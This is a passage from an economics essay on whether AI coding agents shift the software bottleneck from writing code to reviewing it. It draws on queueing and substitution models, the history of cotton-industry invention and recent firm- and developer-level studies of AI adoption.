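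The exact delays depend on how irregular the work is. If every review took the same time, the delays would be about 0.3 weeks and one week. If arrivals were also evenly spaced, there would be no delay until arrivals passed twelve. Most real teams fall between these cases, and their delays still climb steeply near capacity. In some queues, delays are longer than the model predicts because old pull requests no longer fit the code, as Ronacher noted, and need extra work. Review delays can therefore reveal a strain on reviewers before throughput stalls.

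### When faster writing brings worse work

The example so far assumes that every change is good enough to accept. Suppose instead that only 80% are, so the team writes ten changes a week and delivers eight. AI then doubles the writing to twenty a week, but only 60% of the changes are now good enough. The reviewers can still check only twelve a week, so they accept an average of 7.2, which is 10% fewer than before.

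The team breaks even when two thirds of the changes are acceptable. Below that share, it would have done better without the tool. The calculation assumes that bad changes take as long to review as good ones and that reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewers who can reject obviously bad changes in a minute will do better than 7.2. If they hurry and let bad changes through, the number of accepted changes will look good even though faults are reaching users.

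Authors often fix a rejected change and send it back, so a fall in quality can overload the reviewers even if the team starts no more work than before. If reviewers approve 80% of the changes they review, eight new changes a week need ten reviews, but at 60% they need 13.3, which is more than the reviewers can do. *The Production of Service* models this kind of rework at two stations. Each item has a quality score that changes partly at random as people work on it, and a planner decides how much effort to spend at each station. Those decisions affect how many items arrive, because poor work comes back.

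More effort at the first station can therefore relieve the second. The team's writers could write twenty changes a week, but the reviewers can review only twelve. If the writers write twelve and use the remaining time to test them until 90% are acceptable, the team delivers 10.8 a week with the same reviewers. That is 50% more than the 7.2 it delivers when everyone writes as fast as possible.

### When one stage can partly replace another

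When cotton yarn was scarce, Lancashire check makers could use linen instead, but the makers of Blackburn greys could not. Software teams also differ in how far they can reduce their need for review. A team may need less review for each change if its writers add good automated tests and clear explanations, but a team that works on medical devices may have to review everything closely even then.

Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. For two stages of equal weight, the constant-elasticity production function is

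Y = (½W^r + ½R^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is output, W is writing and R is reviewing. Leave aside the reviewers' two spare places and set all three at ten changes a week. Reviewing then stays at ten while writing grows, with these results for weekly output:

| Elasticity | Writing doubles | Writing rises tenfold | Writing is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the minimum rule) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
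| 0.3 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 31.6 | No limit |
| 2 | 14.6 | 43.3 | No limit |

When the elasticity is below one, r is negative, so the writing term shrinks towards zero as writing grows, and output approaches a ceiling set by the reviewing term. At an elasticity of one or above, there is no ceiling. After a modest speed-up, output is similar in both cases: doubling the writing gives between 12.5 and 14.6 for every elasticity from 0.3 to 2. The difference becomes large only when writing gets much faster, so a team's early experience with AI is a poor guide to how much review will limit its output later.

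Economists also use the word "bottleneck" in a long-run sense. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task grows too, or when one more unit of the task becomes infinitely valuable. By that test, review is a bottleneck whenever the elasticity is below one, even in weeks when writing is slower.

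Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a function of this type to the American economy, with many tasks, which they call "weak links", in place of two. In the simplest version of their model, if the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Their baseline elasticity is 0.3, and the evidence for it is indirect. Studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers give values between about 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for tasks must be lower. They also point out that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. Falling prices have outweighed the growth in quantity, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. None of this evidence is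 about writing and reviewing code, where the elasticity could be quite different.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much growth came from giving machines new tasks. They found that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even if the machines had improved just as fast. The percentage is rough because they used ChatGPT's research tool to determine when each task was automated, a method they call "heroic". If they are right, though, a software team would gain more from an AI tool that can do some of the reviewing than from one that writes code even faster.

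Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's calculations, in which total output rises by only 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs. The two-stage formula gives the same 19% if writing is unlimited, the elasticity is 0.2 and no writer takes up reviewing.

At an elasticity of 0.3, the team with unlimited writing finishes 13.5 changes a week if the former writers do nothing else. If half of the team used to write, and they all move to review and are as good at it as the existing reviewers, reviewing doubles and output rises to about 27 changes a week. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their model. As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the remaining ones, so each of those gets more labour.

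Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about how long weak links will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the two groups differ largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the past pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite in about 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

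The elasticity may also affect which stage gets the investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. In the model, when tasks depend on each other, capital goes disproportionately to tasks with little data. When tasks can easily replace each other, capital may go to those that machines already do well, and automation may stay confined to a few of them. A company that could largely replace review with good tests might therefore keep putting money into faster writing.

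### When every step has to be right

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that became brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break up in 1986. In the model, the value of the output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. Suppose a software change is useful only if an engineer specifies, writes and reviews it correctly. If each step goes right 90% of the time, the change works 73% of the time. Doing one step perfectly would raise that only to 81%.

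*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed hours on the others and do them better. Suppose AI writes the code and gets it right 85% of the time, compared with the engineer's 90%. If the engineer uses the extra time to bring the specification and the review up to 95% each, the change now works 77% of the time. The team would be worse off than at the start only if the AI's code were right less than about 81% of the time.

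The outcome here is better than in the earlier example, where quality fell and accepted work dropped to 7.2, because this engineer spends the saved hours on the other steps, while the writers in that example used them to write more. An employer who responds to AI by raising the quota of pull requests is choosing the worse outcome.

Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that automating one task changes the value of automating the rest, so a firm may do best to adopt several tools at once. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. A forecast that only counts how many of a worker's tasks AI can do will therefore overstate job losses.

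### One check for several steps

All of these models leave out the order of the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that order affects how much checking people have to do. In their model, a person can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. If AI does several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last result. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question and has AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report. The data scientist then checks the report, without separately checking the data or the analysis, and presents the findings.

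Whenever an attempt fails the check, AI repeats the whole chain. If one check takes t hours and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected checking time is t/(q₁ × q₂ × …). A longer chain fails more often but needs only one check per attempt.

Suppose the team's six hours of review consist of three two-hour checks, on the plan, the code and the tests. AI now produces all three and gets each right 90% of the time. If people check each one separately, they spend about 6.7 hours on each change, because some work has to be redone and checked again. If they check only the end product, AI succeeds in 73% of its attempts and checking takes 2.7 hours per change on average. The reviewers' 72 hours are then enough for 26 changes a week, compared with fewer than eleven with separate checks, even though nobody reviews any faster.

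The saving assumes that the final check takes just as long however many steps AI has done, which many reviewers would dispute. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain might take longer to check, but reply that adding a step is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than the step would take on its own. For this team, the advantage disappears if the final check takes more than about 4.9 hours. A reviewer who has to work out the plan from the finished code could easily need that long. The model also assumes that failures are independent and that the person always notices them.

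Whether AI saves time on a step can depend more on the adjacent steps than on how well AI does that step. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI gets right 70% of the time and two that it gets right only 30% of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan is to do all four by hand, which takes 28 units of time. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24.

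In another of the paper's examples, AI takes over a step that a person would finish sooner. It is the middle of three steps, and AI gets it right only 30% of the time. The three steps take 35.4 units of time if each goes separately to whichever would finish it sooner, but 15.6 if AI does them all, even though only about one attempt in four succeeds. The first step would take a person 25 units, and AI almost always gets it right, so avoiding that work is worth many failed attempts.

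To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined an American database of occupations and a catalogue of business processes with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. Steps done with AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict, and a given kind of step was more likely to involve AI when its neighbours did. When a job's AI-suitable steps were scattered, people used AI for fewer of them. The occupational database does not list tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model arrange them, but practitioners had already put the business processes in order. These patterns fit the model, but the data cover only where people used AI, not whether they skipped the checks in between, which is what matters for a review bottleneck.

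If chaining works as described, the pressure on reviewers could ease suddenly. In a two-step example from the same paper, AI quality runs from zero to one. The firm uses no AI below 0.5 and uses it only for the easier step between 0.5 and about 0.92. Above 0.92, it gives AI both steps and checks the work once. A small improvement near 0.92 can therefore lead the firm to hand over the second step, while a larger improvement at 0.7 only makes the existing arrangement a little cheaper.

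### What moves a bottleneck and what removes it

The bottleneck moves only if one stage speeds up by more than the slack in another. The team's reviewers can initially handle 20% more changes than its writers produce. If AI speeds up writing by 15%, writing is still the bottleneck, though changes now wait much longer for review. If AI doubles the speed of both writing and reviewing, output doubles and writing is still the bottleneck.

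Weak demand can also keep review from becoming the bottleneck. If customers want only ten changes a week, a company with a faster writing tool needs fewer writers, and its reviewers are no busier. Cotton weavers became scarce only because demand for cloth grew along with the supply of yarn.

Moving staff can clear the queue, but the team's estimated output of 17.5 changes a week depends on writers reviewing as quickly as the reviewers do. If the writers take twice as long, output drops to 14.8. They may improve with practice, though retraining took a year at the Lowell mills. Passing work between people also takes time, because the next person has to learn what has been done and why. Demirer and colleagues point out that this is easier with a finished design than with a half-finished one. Their example is a professor who wipes the board during a lecture, even though a cleaner is paid less,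 because finding a cleaner at that moment would cost more.

Some rules keep the bottleneck where it is. If a company lets only its two most senior engineers approve changes, and together they can approve twelve a week, the other engineers can prepare the changes better but cannot approve any themselves.

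## When a bottleneck attracts invention

A company with a long queue of unreviewed code has a reason to look for faster ways to review it. It also has a reason to look for cheaper servers and offices, because a pound saved on those is worth as much as a pound saved on review. The wish to save money therefore doesn't by itself explain why inventors would work on the bottleneck in particular.

### Why high costs are not enough

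In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes expensive compared with the others, people try to invent ways to use less of it. Europe's capital had grown faster than its labour force for centuries, and he thought this explained why so many inventions saved labour.

Rosenberg (1969) set out later economists' objections in *The Direction of Technological Change*. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, so when wages rise it will welcome any invention that saves money, including one that saves only materials. It may not need an invention, since it can often switch to a known method that uses fewer workers.

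The point about total costs applies when inventions save the same amount of money, but not when they save the same percentage of a cost. Suppose a mill spends £60 a week on labour and £40 on materials, and wages then rise by a third. An invention that saves a tenth of the labour was worth £6 a week before the rise and is worth £8 after it, while one that saves a tenth of the materials is still worth £4. If inventors expect similar percentage savings on labour and materials, higher wages do give them a reason to concentrate on labour.

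Rosenberg agreed that inventors and firms wanted profit, but he thought this motive was too general to explain why they worked on a particular problem at a particular time. Most firms cannot search in every direction, so they start from the equipment they have and work on whatever restricts them most. Rosenberg therefore looked for "focusing devices", events that made one problem hard to ignore.

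### Imbalances, strikes and interrupted supplies

Some of his examples are imbalances between connected processes. In the 1890s, bicycle makers began to shape the outside of steel wheel hubs with a forming tool, which worked faster than the drills for the inside. They could not get the full benefit of the faster tool until they adopted a drill with an oil channel, which cooled the cutting edge and cleared away the chips. Gunmakers already used such drills for barrels, so the bicycle makers mostly had to find and adapt a solution rather than invent one.

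High-speed steel required more new design work. In 1900 Frederick W. Taylor and his associates demonstrated cutting tools that could take heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous limit of about 22. Existing lathes could neither run that fast nor bear the strain, so their makers redesigned the frames, transmissions and controls. Some of the new features, such as gears that let the operator change speed by moving a lever, were useful well beyond the original problem.

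Strikes could also prompt invention. When boilermakers stopped work at William Fairbairn's factory in Manchester, he developed a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets with it in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day. Rosenberg thought employers feared stoppages more than high wages, because a firm might not survive a stoppage.

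He also attributes Richard Roberts's self-acting mule of 1825 to a strike by mule spinners, which led Manchester manufacturers to ask Roberts for help. This account fits poorly with the longer version of the cotton story, in which Roberts built the mule because his fast loom had left weavers short of yarn again.

Much of the testimony about strikes comes from employers and their admirers, who had reason to blame the unions. Some of it also concerns the adoption of machines rather than their invention. The biographer Samuel Smiles, for example, listed the self-acting mule among the machines that manufacturers refused to use until strikes forced them to.

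When wars cut off supplies, inventors worked on substitutes, knowing that these would have buyers. In the First World War, a British blockade deprived Germany of Chilean nitrates, and German chemists perfected a way of fixing nitrogen from the air. In the Second World War, Japan's occupation of south-east Asia cut off natural rubber, and American researchers developed a synthetic rubber industry.

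Rosenberg admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. He mostly chose successful inventions and looked for trouble that came before them, which a historian can usually find. He even included the flying shuttle among his imbalances. But he noted that the problems in his examples had solutions "within the capacity of society at the time". He also thought the people who met a problem had to be able to work on it. Factories had engineers on hand, but farmers rarely knew enough genetics or soil chemistry to solve their own problems, many of which had to wait for agricultural colleges.

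The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part of a growing system that holds back the rest. Universal Principles of Design's *Reverse Salient* traces the term to warfare, where it means a section of an advancing force that has fallen behind.

Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the ship's compass as an example. Shipbuilders had replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, both of which disturbed magnetic compasses. Naval guns could also fire farther, so a small compass error now caused a larger miss. Elmer Sperry and other inventors worked on the problem with money from the naval arms race. By the First World War, several had introduced gyrocompasses, which magnetic fields do not affect.

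Changes elsewhere on the ship had made the compass less accurate rather than slower, so Hughes's idea covers failures of quality as well as shortages of capacity. Sperry also found that established manufacturers seldom wanted to give up products they had already invested in. He often had to set up a business to make and sell an invention after solving the technical problem.

### What an inventor can expect to earn

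*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) approaches the question through inventors' profits. In its model, firms make goods with two inputs, and machine makers decide which input to design machines for. Goods made with a scarce input sell for more, so a machine that helps make them is worth more, which Acemoglu calls the price effect. But an abundant input gives machines more work to do, and he calls this the market-size effect.

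The value of a new machine design for one of the inputs is

V = βp^(1/α)Z/r,

where p is the price of the good made with that input, Z is the quantity of the input, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. If Z doubles and p does not change, the design is worth twice as much. But a larger supply of the input also means a larger supply of the good, which lowers p. The fall in price is small when buyers can easily replace one good with the other, and large when they cannot.

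The elasticity of substitution, σ, therefore determines which effect is stronger. In the long run, the relative technology level of two inputs is proportional to their relative supply raised to the power σ − 1, and their relative price is proportional to their relative supply raised to the power σ − 2. The table shows what happens when input A becomes twice as plentiful relative to input B, with all starting values set at 1.

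| Elasticity | Technology for A relative to B | Relative price of A before new inventions | Relative price of A after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.79 | 2 |

Suppose A is writing code, B is reviewing it, and AI has doubled the supply of writing. Inventors favour review if the elasticity is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti used for tasks across the American economy, but they put even more effort into writing if it is 2. So, at least in this model, a review bottleneck attracts invention only if the elasticity is below one.

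Acemoglu (2010), in *When does labor scarcity encourage innovation?*, found that a shortage of workers encourages a new technology if the technology reduces the amount that one more worker would add to output, and discourages it if the technology increases that amount. A program that could review code unaided would make an extra reviewer less valuable, so a shortage of reviewers would encourage its development. A program that helped each reviewer read faster could make an extra reviewer more valuable, and a shortage would leave it with fewer users. Acemoglu found that technology reduces the value of extra workers in some plausible settings but not in many standard models of the economy.

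### A shortage of American cotton

In their review *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, Hemous and Olsen consider it increasingly evident that economic incentives affect the direction of technology. One of the clearest tests comes from the cotton industry, a century after the jenny. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014, published in *Econometrica* in 2015) examines what British inventors did when the American Civil War cut off most of the industry's raw cotton.

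In 1860 the United States supplied 77% of Britain's cotton imports and India 17%. After the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union Navy blockaded the southern ports, and by 1862 India's share had reached 74%. India and the smaller suppliers could not make up the whole loss. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

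Indian cotton was harder to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the saw gins that Americans used to remove seeds tended to cut the fibre. Middlemen added dirt or salt water to make the cotton heavier, and exporters pressed it so tightly for shipping that it was hard to loosen. The main obstacles therefore came at the start of the process, when workers had to remove seeds and dirt without damaging the fibre.

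Hanlon collected British patent applications from 1855 to 1876 and sorted them by machine type, using the Patent Office's categories. Three types mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, the openers and scutchers that loosened and cleaned the fibre, and the parts of carding machines that removed dirt. Hanlon compared these three with 19 other types of preparation and spinning machinery.

Before the war, the three types made up about 4% to 6% of the patents in the whole group. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. Carding patents rose first, patents for openers and scutchers peaked in 1862–63, and gin patents peaked in 1863–64. After adjusting for differences between machine types and for changes that affected all of them, Hanlon found that wartime patents for the three types were about three times as high as expected from the other 19. Patents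 for weaving and finishing did not increase.

Factory records show that new designs went into production. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, had apparently made no gins before the war, but it sold four designs in about four years. It also received 53 orders to alter existing carding machines, at least 1,085 in total. Hanlon estimates that British mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–68. For this estimate, Hanlon assumes that the switch to Indian cotton caused the whole increase in waste between 1860 and 1862.

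Prices also moved roughly as Acemoglu's model predicts. Indian cotton first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when its relative supply rose. Its relative price began to recover in October 1862 and was back to the pre-war level in 1863, even though Indian cotton was still far more plentiful than before. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to interest many inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

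The model predicts a full recovery in price if the elasticity is about 2. The economist Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated it at 1.96. Hanlon's own estimates were above 5.5 but very imprecise, and at 5.5 the long-run formula implies that the relative price rises more than elevenfold each time relative supply doubles. The recovery also began before gin patents peaked. Hanlon replies that many other improvements had already appeared by then, and that buyers would have taken expected improvements into account because cotton could be stored. This is plausible, but it makes the prices weaker evidence than the patents.

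The patent result also has limits. It rests on only three machine types for Indian cotton, so chance is hard to rule out. When Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three types, almost none showed such a large rise, but in a much stricter test the result was only just significant at the 5% level. For patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years, a sign of quality, the estimated rise was nearly fourfold but did not pass the stricter test. Hanlon also could not rule out that machine makers invented more because they learned from building more equipment for Indian cotton, rather than because they expected the research to be profitable.

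Even so, this is better evidence that a shortage can steer invention than anything from the 1760s. The shortage had a known date and an outside cause, and the Patent Office had already sorted the inventions by type. But inventors mostly worked on making the substitute usable, and by Hanlon's estimate the waste from other cotton hardly changed. A shortage of human reviewers might similarly lead inventors to work on automated checks rather than faster human reading.

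### Four conditions, tested on the jenny and the power loom

These cases suggest that a bottleneck attracts effective invention under four conditions. Someone who can act on the shortage has to notice it, and someone has to profit from relieving it. People also have to be able to tell whether an attempt has worked, and a solution has to be technically feasible.

Hargreaves was a weaver near Blackburn, so he almost certainly noticed the shortage of weft in his own work. The manufacturers who expected a shortage of weavers had ruled out a weaving machine, and Cartwright learned of the problem only through a chance conversation.

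It is harder to establish whether anyone profited from relieving the yarn shortage. Hicks's explanation requires a rising price, but spinning done within a weaver's own household had no price.

The household could still lose money by having too little yarn. Suppose a family could spin enough weft for four days of weaving a week, but the weaver could work six. With enough yarn for the other two days, he could make 50% more cloth. Economists call the gain from slightly relaxing a limit its shadow price, and it can be high even when nobody buys or sells the scarce item. The rates neighbours charged for spinning would also have given the weaver a rough idea of what the yarn was worth.

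A weaver who built a jenny for his own family would receive this gain directly, without selling any machines. The machine makers in Acemoglu's model need a market large enough to repay the cost of a design, but someone who invents for his own use may not. No surviving evidence shows that Hargreaves reasoned this way, but he could have had an incentive even though household spinning earned no wage.

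An invention also has to be more profitable than other ways of relieving the bottleneck. Cotton manufacturers had less reason to pay for a power loom while they could hire more hand weavers, and worsted makers had less reason to pay for a spinning machine while they could buy yarn from farther away.

Success was easy to recognise in both spinning and weaving. A weaver knew within hours whether jenny yarn would hold together on his loom, and anyone could see Cartwright's early loom snapping its warp threads. Some other problems give much less feedback. Rosenberg mentions that inventors rushed to patent safety devices after fires at sea, but a shipowner who bought one might not find out whether it worked until the next fire.

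The jenny and the power loom differed most in technical difficulty. The jenny multiplied a familiar motion, and soft yarn was good enough. The power loom had to keep a whole warp intact while running at speed, which took inventors decades to achieve.

Inventors' efforts did not always relieve a bottleneck, as the early improvements to the power loom and the failed spinning wheels of the 1760s show. Rosenberg points out in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovative firms have historically had high failure rates. A count of patents or new companies can therefore show that a bottleneck has attracted inventors, but determining whether they have relieved it requires a measure such as the mills' cotton waste.

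The Civil War patents show how much technical difficulty can affect when inventions are patented, even when the shortage is the same. British firms had long experience with carding machines and could often adapt them by changing a part, so carding patents rose first. The firms had little experience with gins and often had to design whole new machines, and gin patents peaked only in the third year of the war.

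## Measuring the bottleneck in AI-assisted software work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether faster coding makes review the bottleneck. The two Harvard economists found that firms with AI coding agents write much more code and take far longer to review it, but finish only slightly more work. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

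The study's November revision covers 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and 445 million work events between January 2021 and August 2026, according to the newsletter essay *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The events include code changes on GitHub, calendar meetings, and tasks in Jira, a program companies use to assign and track work. The researchers can use these records to follow work from the first lines of code to the finished product.

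The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Suppose one firm starts using agents in June and a similar firm starts in December. Between June and November, engineers go from ten pull requests a month to fourteen at the first firm, and from ten to eleven at the second. The estimated effect of the agents is three extra pull requests a month, because the first firm would probably have gained one without them, as the second did.

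The comparison works only if early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing of adoption depends largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small trials. That is reasonable, but a firm may also tighten its review rules when it buys agents. The estimates would then combine the effects of the agents and the new rules.

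The estimates are also for whole firms rather than individual users. In an earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as having adopted AI from the day it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two interactive coding tools. A measure like this averages engineers who use AI all day with others who never open it, so the effect on a regular user is probably larger than the firm-wide estimate.

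### More code and slightly more finished work

The table compares the study's August and November versions. The August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study.

| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version (718 firms, data to March 2026) | November version (655 firms, data to August 2026) |
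|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

A Jira issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product, so resolved issues are a fairly good measure of throughput. On the November figures, each resolved issue takes about 19% more pull requests and 27% more code than before.

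The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, and the November estimate is just above that limit. The five extra months of data cover newer agents, which may have helped firms finish more. But the set of firms also changed, and the result is borderline, so it could be partly chance.

Counting issues would miss a gain if engineers used AI to take on bigger ones. For the August version, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. They also counted completed epics, the larger projects or features tracked in Jira, and found no significant rise.

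AI assistants, the earlier tools that suggest code while an engineer works, had much smaller effects. In the August version, they raised lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither result was statistically significant. In the November version, their effect on resolved issues was essentially zero. Because assistants did not speed up coding very much, they are only a weak test of whether the bottleneck moves.

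### What happened at review

In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Woodruff also reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and that the active review took 58.5% longer. These three figures cannot all describe the same average, because a total cannot grow by a smaller percentage than both of its parts. They probably come from separate estimates. The longer wait is the clearest sign of strain, since it means finished code is waiting for people to review it.

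In the August version, reviewers also asked for changes on 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, while the size of pull requests did not change significantly. Pipeline Mag concludes that firms have a problem with code quality rather than quantity.

Reviewers probably had more work both because firms produced more pull requests and because reviewers sent back a larger share of them. If reviewers send back 13% of what they see, a pull request needs an average of 1.15 reviews before approval. At 25% it needs 1.33, which is 16% more. Firms also produced 23% more pull requests, so reviewers had about 43% more reviews to do, and most of that increase came from the additional pull requests. This calculation assumes that a corrected pull request is as likely to be sent back as a new one, and that every review takes equally long.

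Stricter standards may explain some of the extra requests. A junior engineer told the researchers that after AI-generated commits caused outages, new rules required senior approval for AI-generated code. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on this engineer's project, and he or she reviewed the junior's work about once a week. Reading faster would do little to speed up a change that spends most of the week waiting for review.

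Bug reports per developer did not change significantly in the November version, and the estimate is a slight fall. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most overloaded teams approve code without really reading it, and that teams using AI ship software that breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the study. He now thinks the slower reviews show that reviewers are catching faults and sending the code back.

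He still has reservations, because firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and because a count of bug reports in Jira is a poor guide to serious outages, on which the study has no data. Some faults also take months to appear, so code released in the summer of 2026 had little time to generate reports before the data ended in August.

### Moving people into review

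Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut labour spent on coding by 22.7% and increased labour spent on review by 43.4%. If the time moved only between these two activities, review grew from about a third of their combined total to about half.

Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI company &above, gives a similar proportion in an article by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. He says review is now about half of a developer's job. One project at the company used to have three or four open pull requests at a time and now has more than 20.

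Engineers report changes in the same direction. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), which proposed the term "supervisory engineering work", surveyed engineers twice, six months apart. The first questionnaire had 158 respondents, 95 of whom also completed the second. Besides the shift towards verifying, participants reported spending less time on most development tasks, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. However, people often misjudge how they spend their working hours.

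Estimated review labour rose by 43.4% while the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, so reviewers did only about 6% more work on each one. Yet "active" review time per pull request rose by 58.5%. Much of that extra time was therefore probably spent waiting for the author to make corrections or for the reviewer to return to them. Woodruff's view that firms responded by "reading harder" may be true of the total effort, but the effort per change seems to have risen only a little.

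However, resolved issues rose by only 13.7%, so each one took about 26% more review labour than before.

Firms may find it hard to keep adding reviewers. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. He compares this with 17.2% for reviewers chosen at random, but the two figures add up to 100%, so the second may be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code. Either way, most reviews depend on knowledge that a new employee lacks. Engineers traditionally gained much of this knowledge by writing the code, so it may become scarcer as agents write more of the code.

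In the November version, 79.1% of firms had also adopted an AI review tool, but people still did most of the reviewing. By March 2026 the tools wrote 23.3% of review comments and appeared on 10.8% of pull requests. Reviews still slowed down, though they might have slowed more without the tools.

### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed individual developers instead of firms. It combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared adopters with similar developers before and after adoption.

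The researchers distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code, interactive agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone until they finish a task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request, by 40%. The gain reached 140% when developers also used interactive agents and 180% when they added autonomous ones. But the 180% rise in commits came with a rise of only about 50% in projects and 30% in releases, the versions published for people to use.

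The gap is even wider for lines of code. Developers with interactive agents produced 741% more lines but only 20% more releases (Quartz, 2026). Their pull requests rose by 65%, according to *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), an article on the study from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). With autocomplete alone, lines rose by 228% and releases by 10%.

These gains are much larger than those in Chen and Stratton's firms, partly because this study followed people who actually used the tools. The rises of 741% and 65% also imply that the average pull request became about five times as long, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size. Companies may require engineers to keep changes small enough to review, while a developer working alone on GitHub may have no reviewer.

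Human bottlenecks may explain only part of the gap between commits and releases. An agent may commit its work more often than a person would, or write a long program where a short one would do, without giving users anything extra. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a simple count of releases would miss.

The study attributes much of the gap to people's work after the coding stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 for the American economy. Under the two-stage formula with that elasticity and equal weights, a 180% rise in coding would raise output by 24%, and unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

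The measured rise in releases was about 30%, so the simple formula is not far off. If it is roughly right, these developers have already gained nearly all they can from faster coding alone. Pipeline Mag reports that among more than 500,000 developers, commits rose 240% and projects rose 80%, but releases rose only 30%, which would fit this pattern.

The elasticity covers everything people do after the AI has written the code, including review, integration and release. It therefore suggests that human work limits output but cannot show which part does. It also comes from developers who used AI between 2022 and 2026 and could rise if agents take over more of the later stages.

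### More apps but no more users

Customers could also limit the amount of useful software that developers deliver. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise as much as the number of apps.

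The growth in new apps began after the middle of 2025. According to 虎嗅网, it was faster in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store than in Google Play. Across all four marketplaces, the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Most of the growth came from apps with hardly any users.

One explanation is that the extra apps are worse or less useful than the ones people would have published anyway. Developers would then need better ideas and designs, and faster code review would not help much. Another is that good apps go unnoticed, or that people have no time for more of them, so the limit is marketing or users' attention. If people who try the new apps keep using them as often as they used earlier ones, the problem is probably that too few people notice them.

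Cheaper cotton cloth brought in more buyers, but many apps were already free, so cheaper coding cannot attract users to them by lowering the price. It can only produce apps that more people want, or serve small groups whose needs were previously too expensive to meet. The developer of an app for a small group may be satisfied with ten users, even though the app adds nothing noticeable to total usage.

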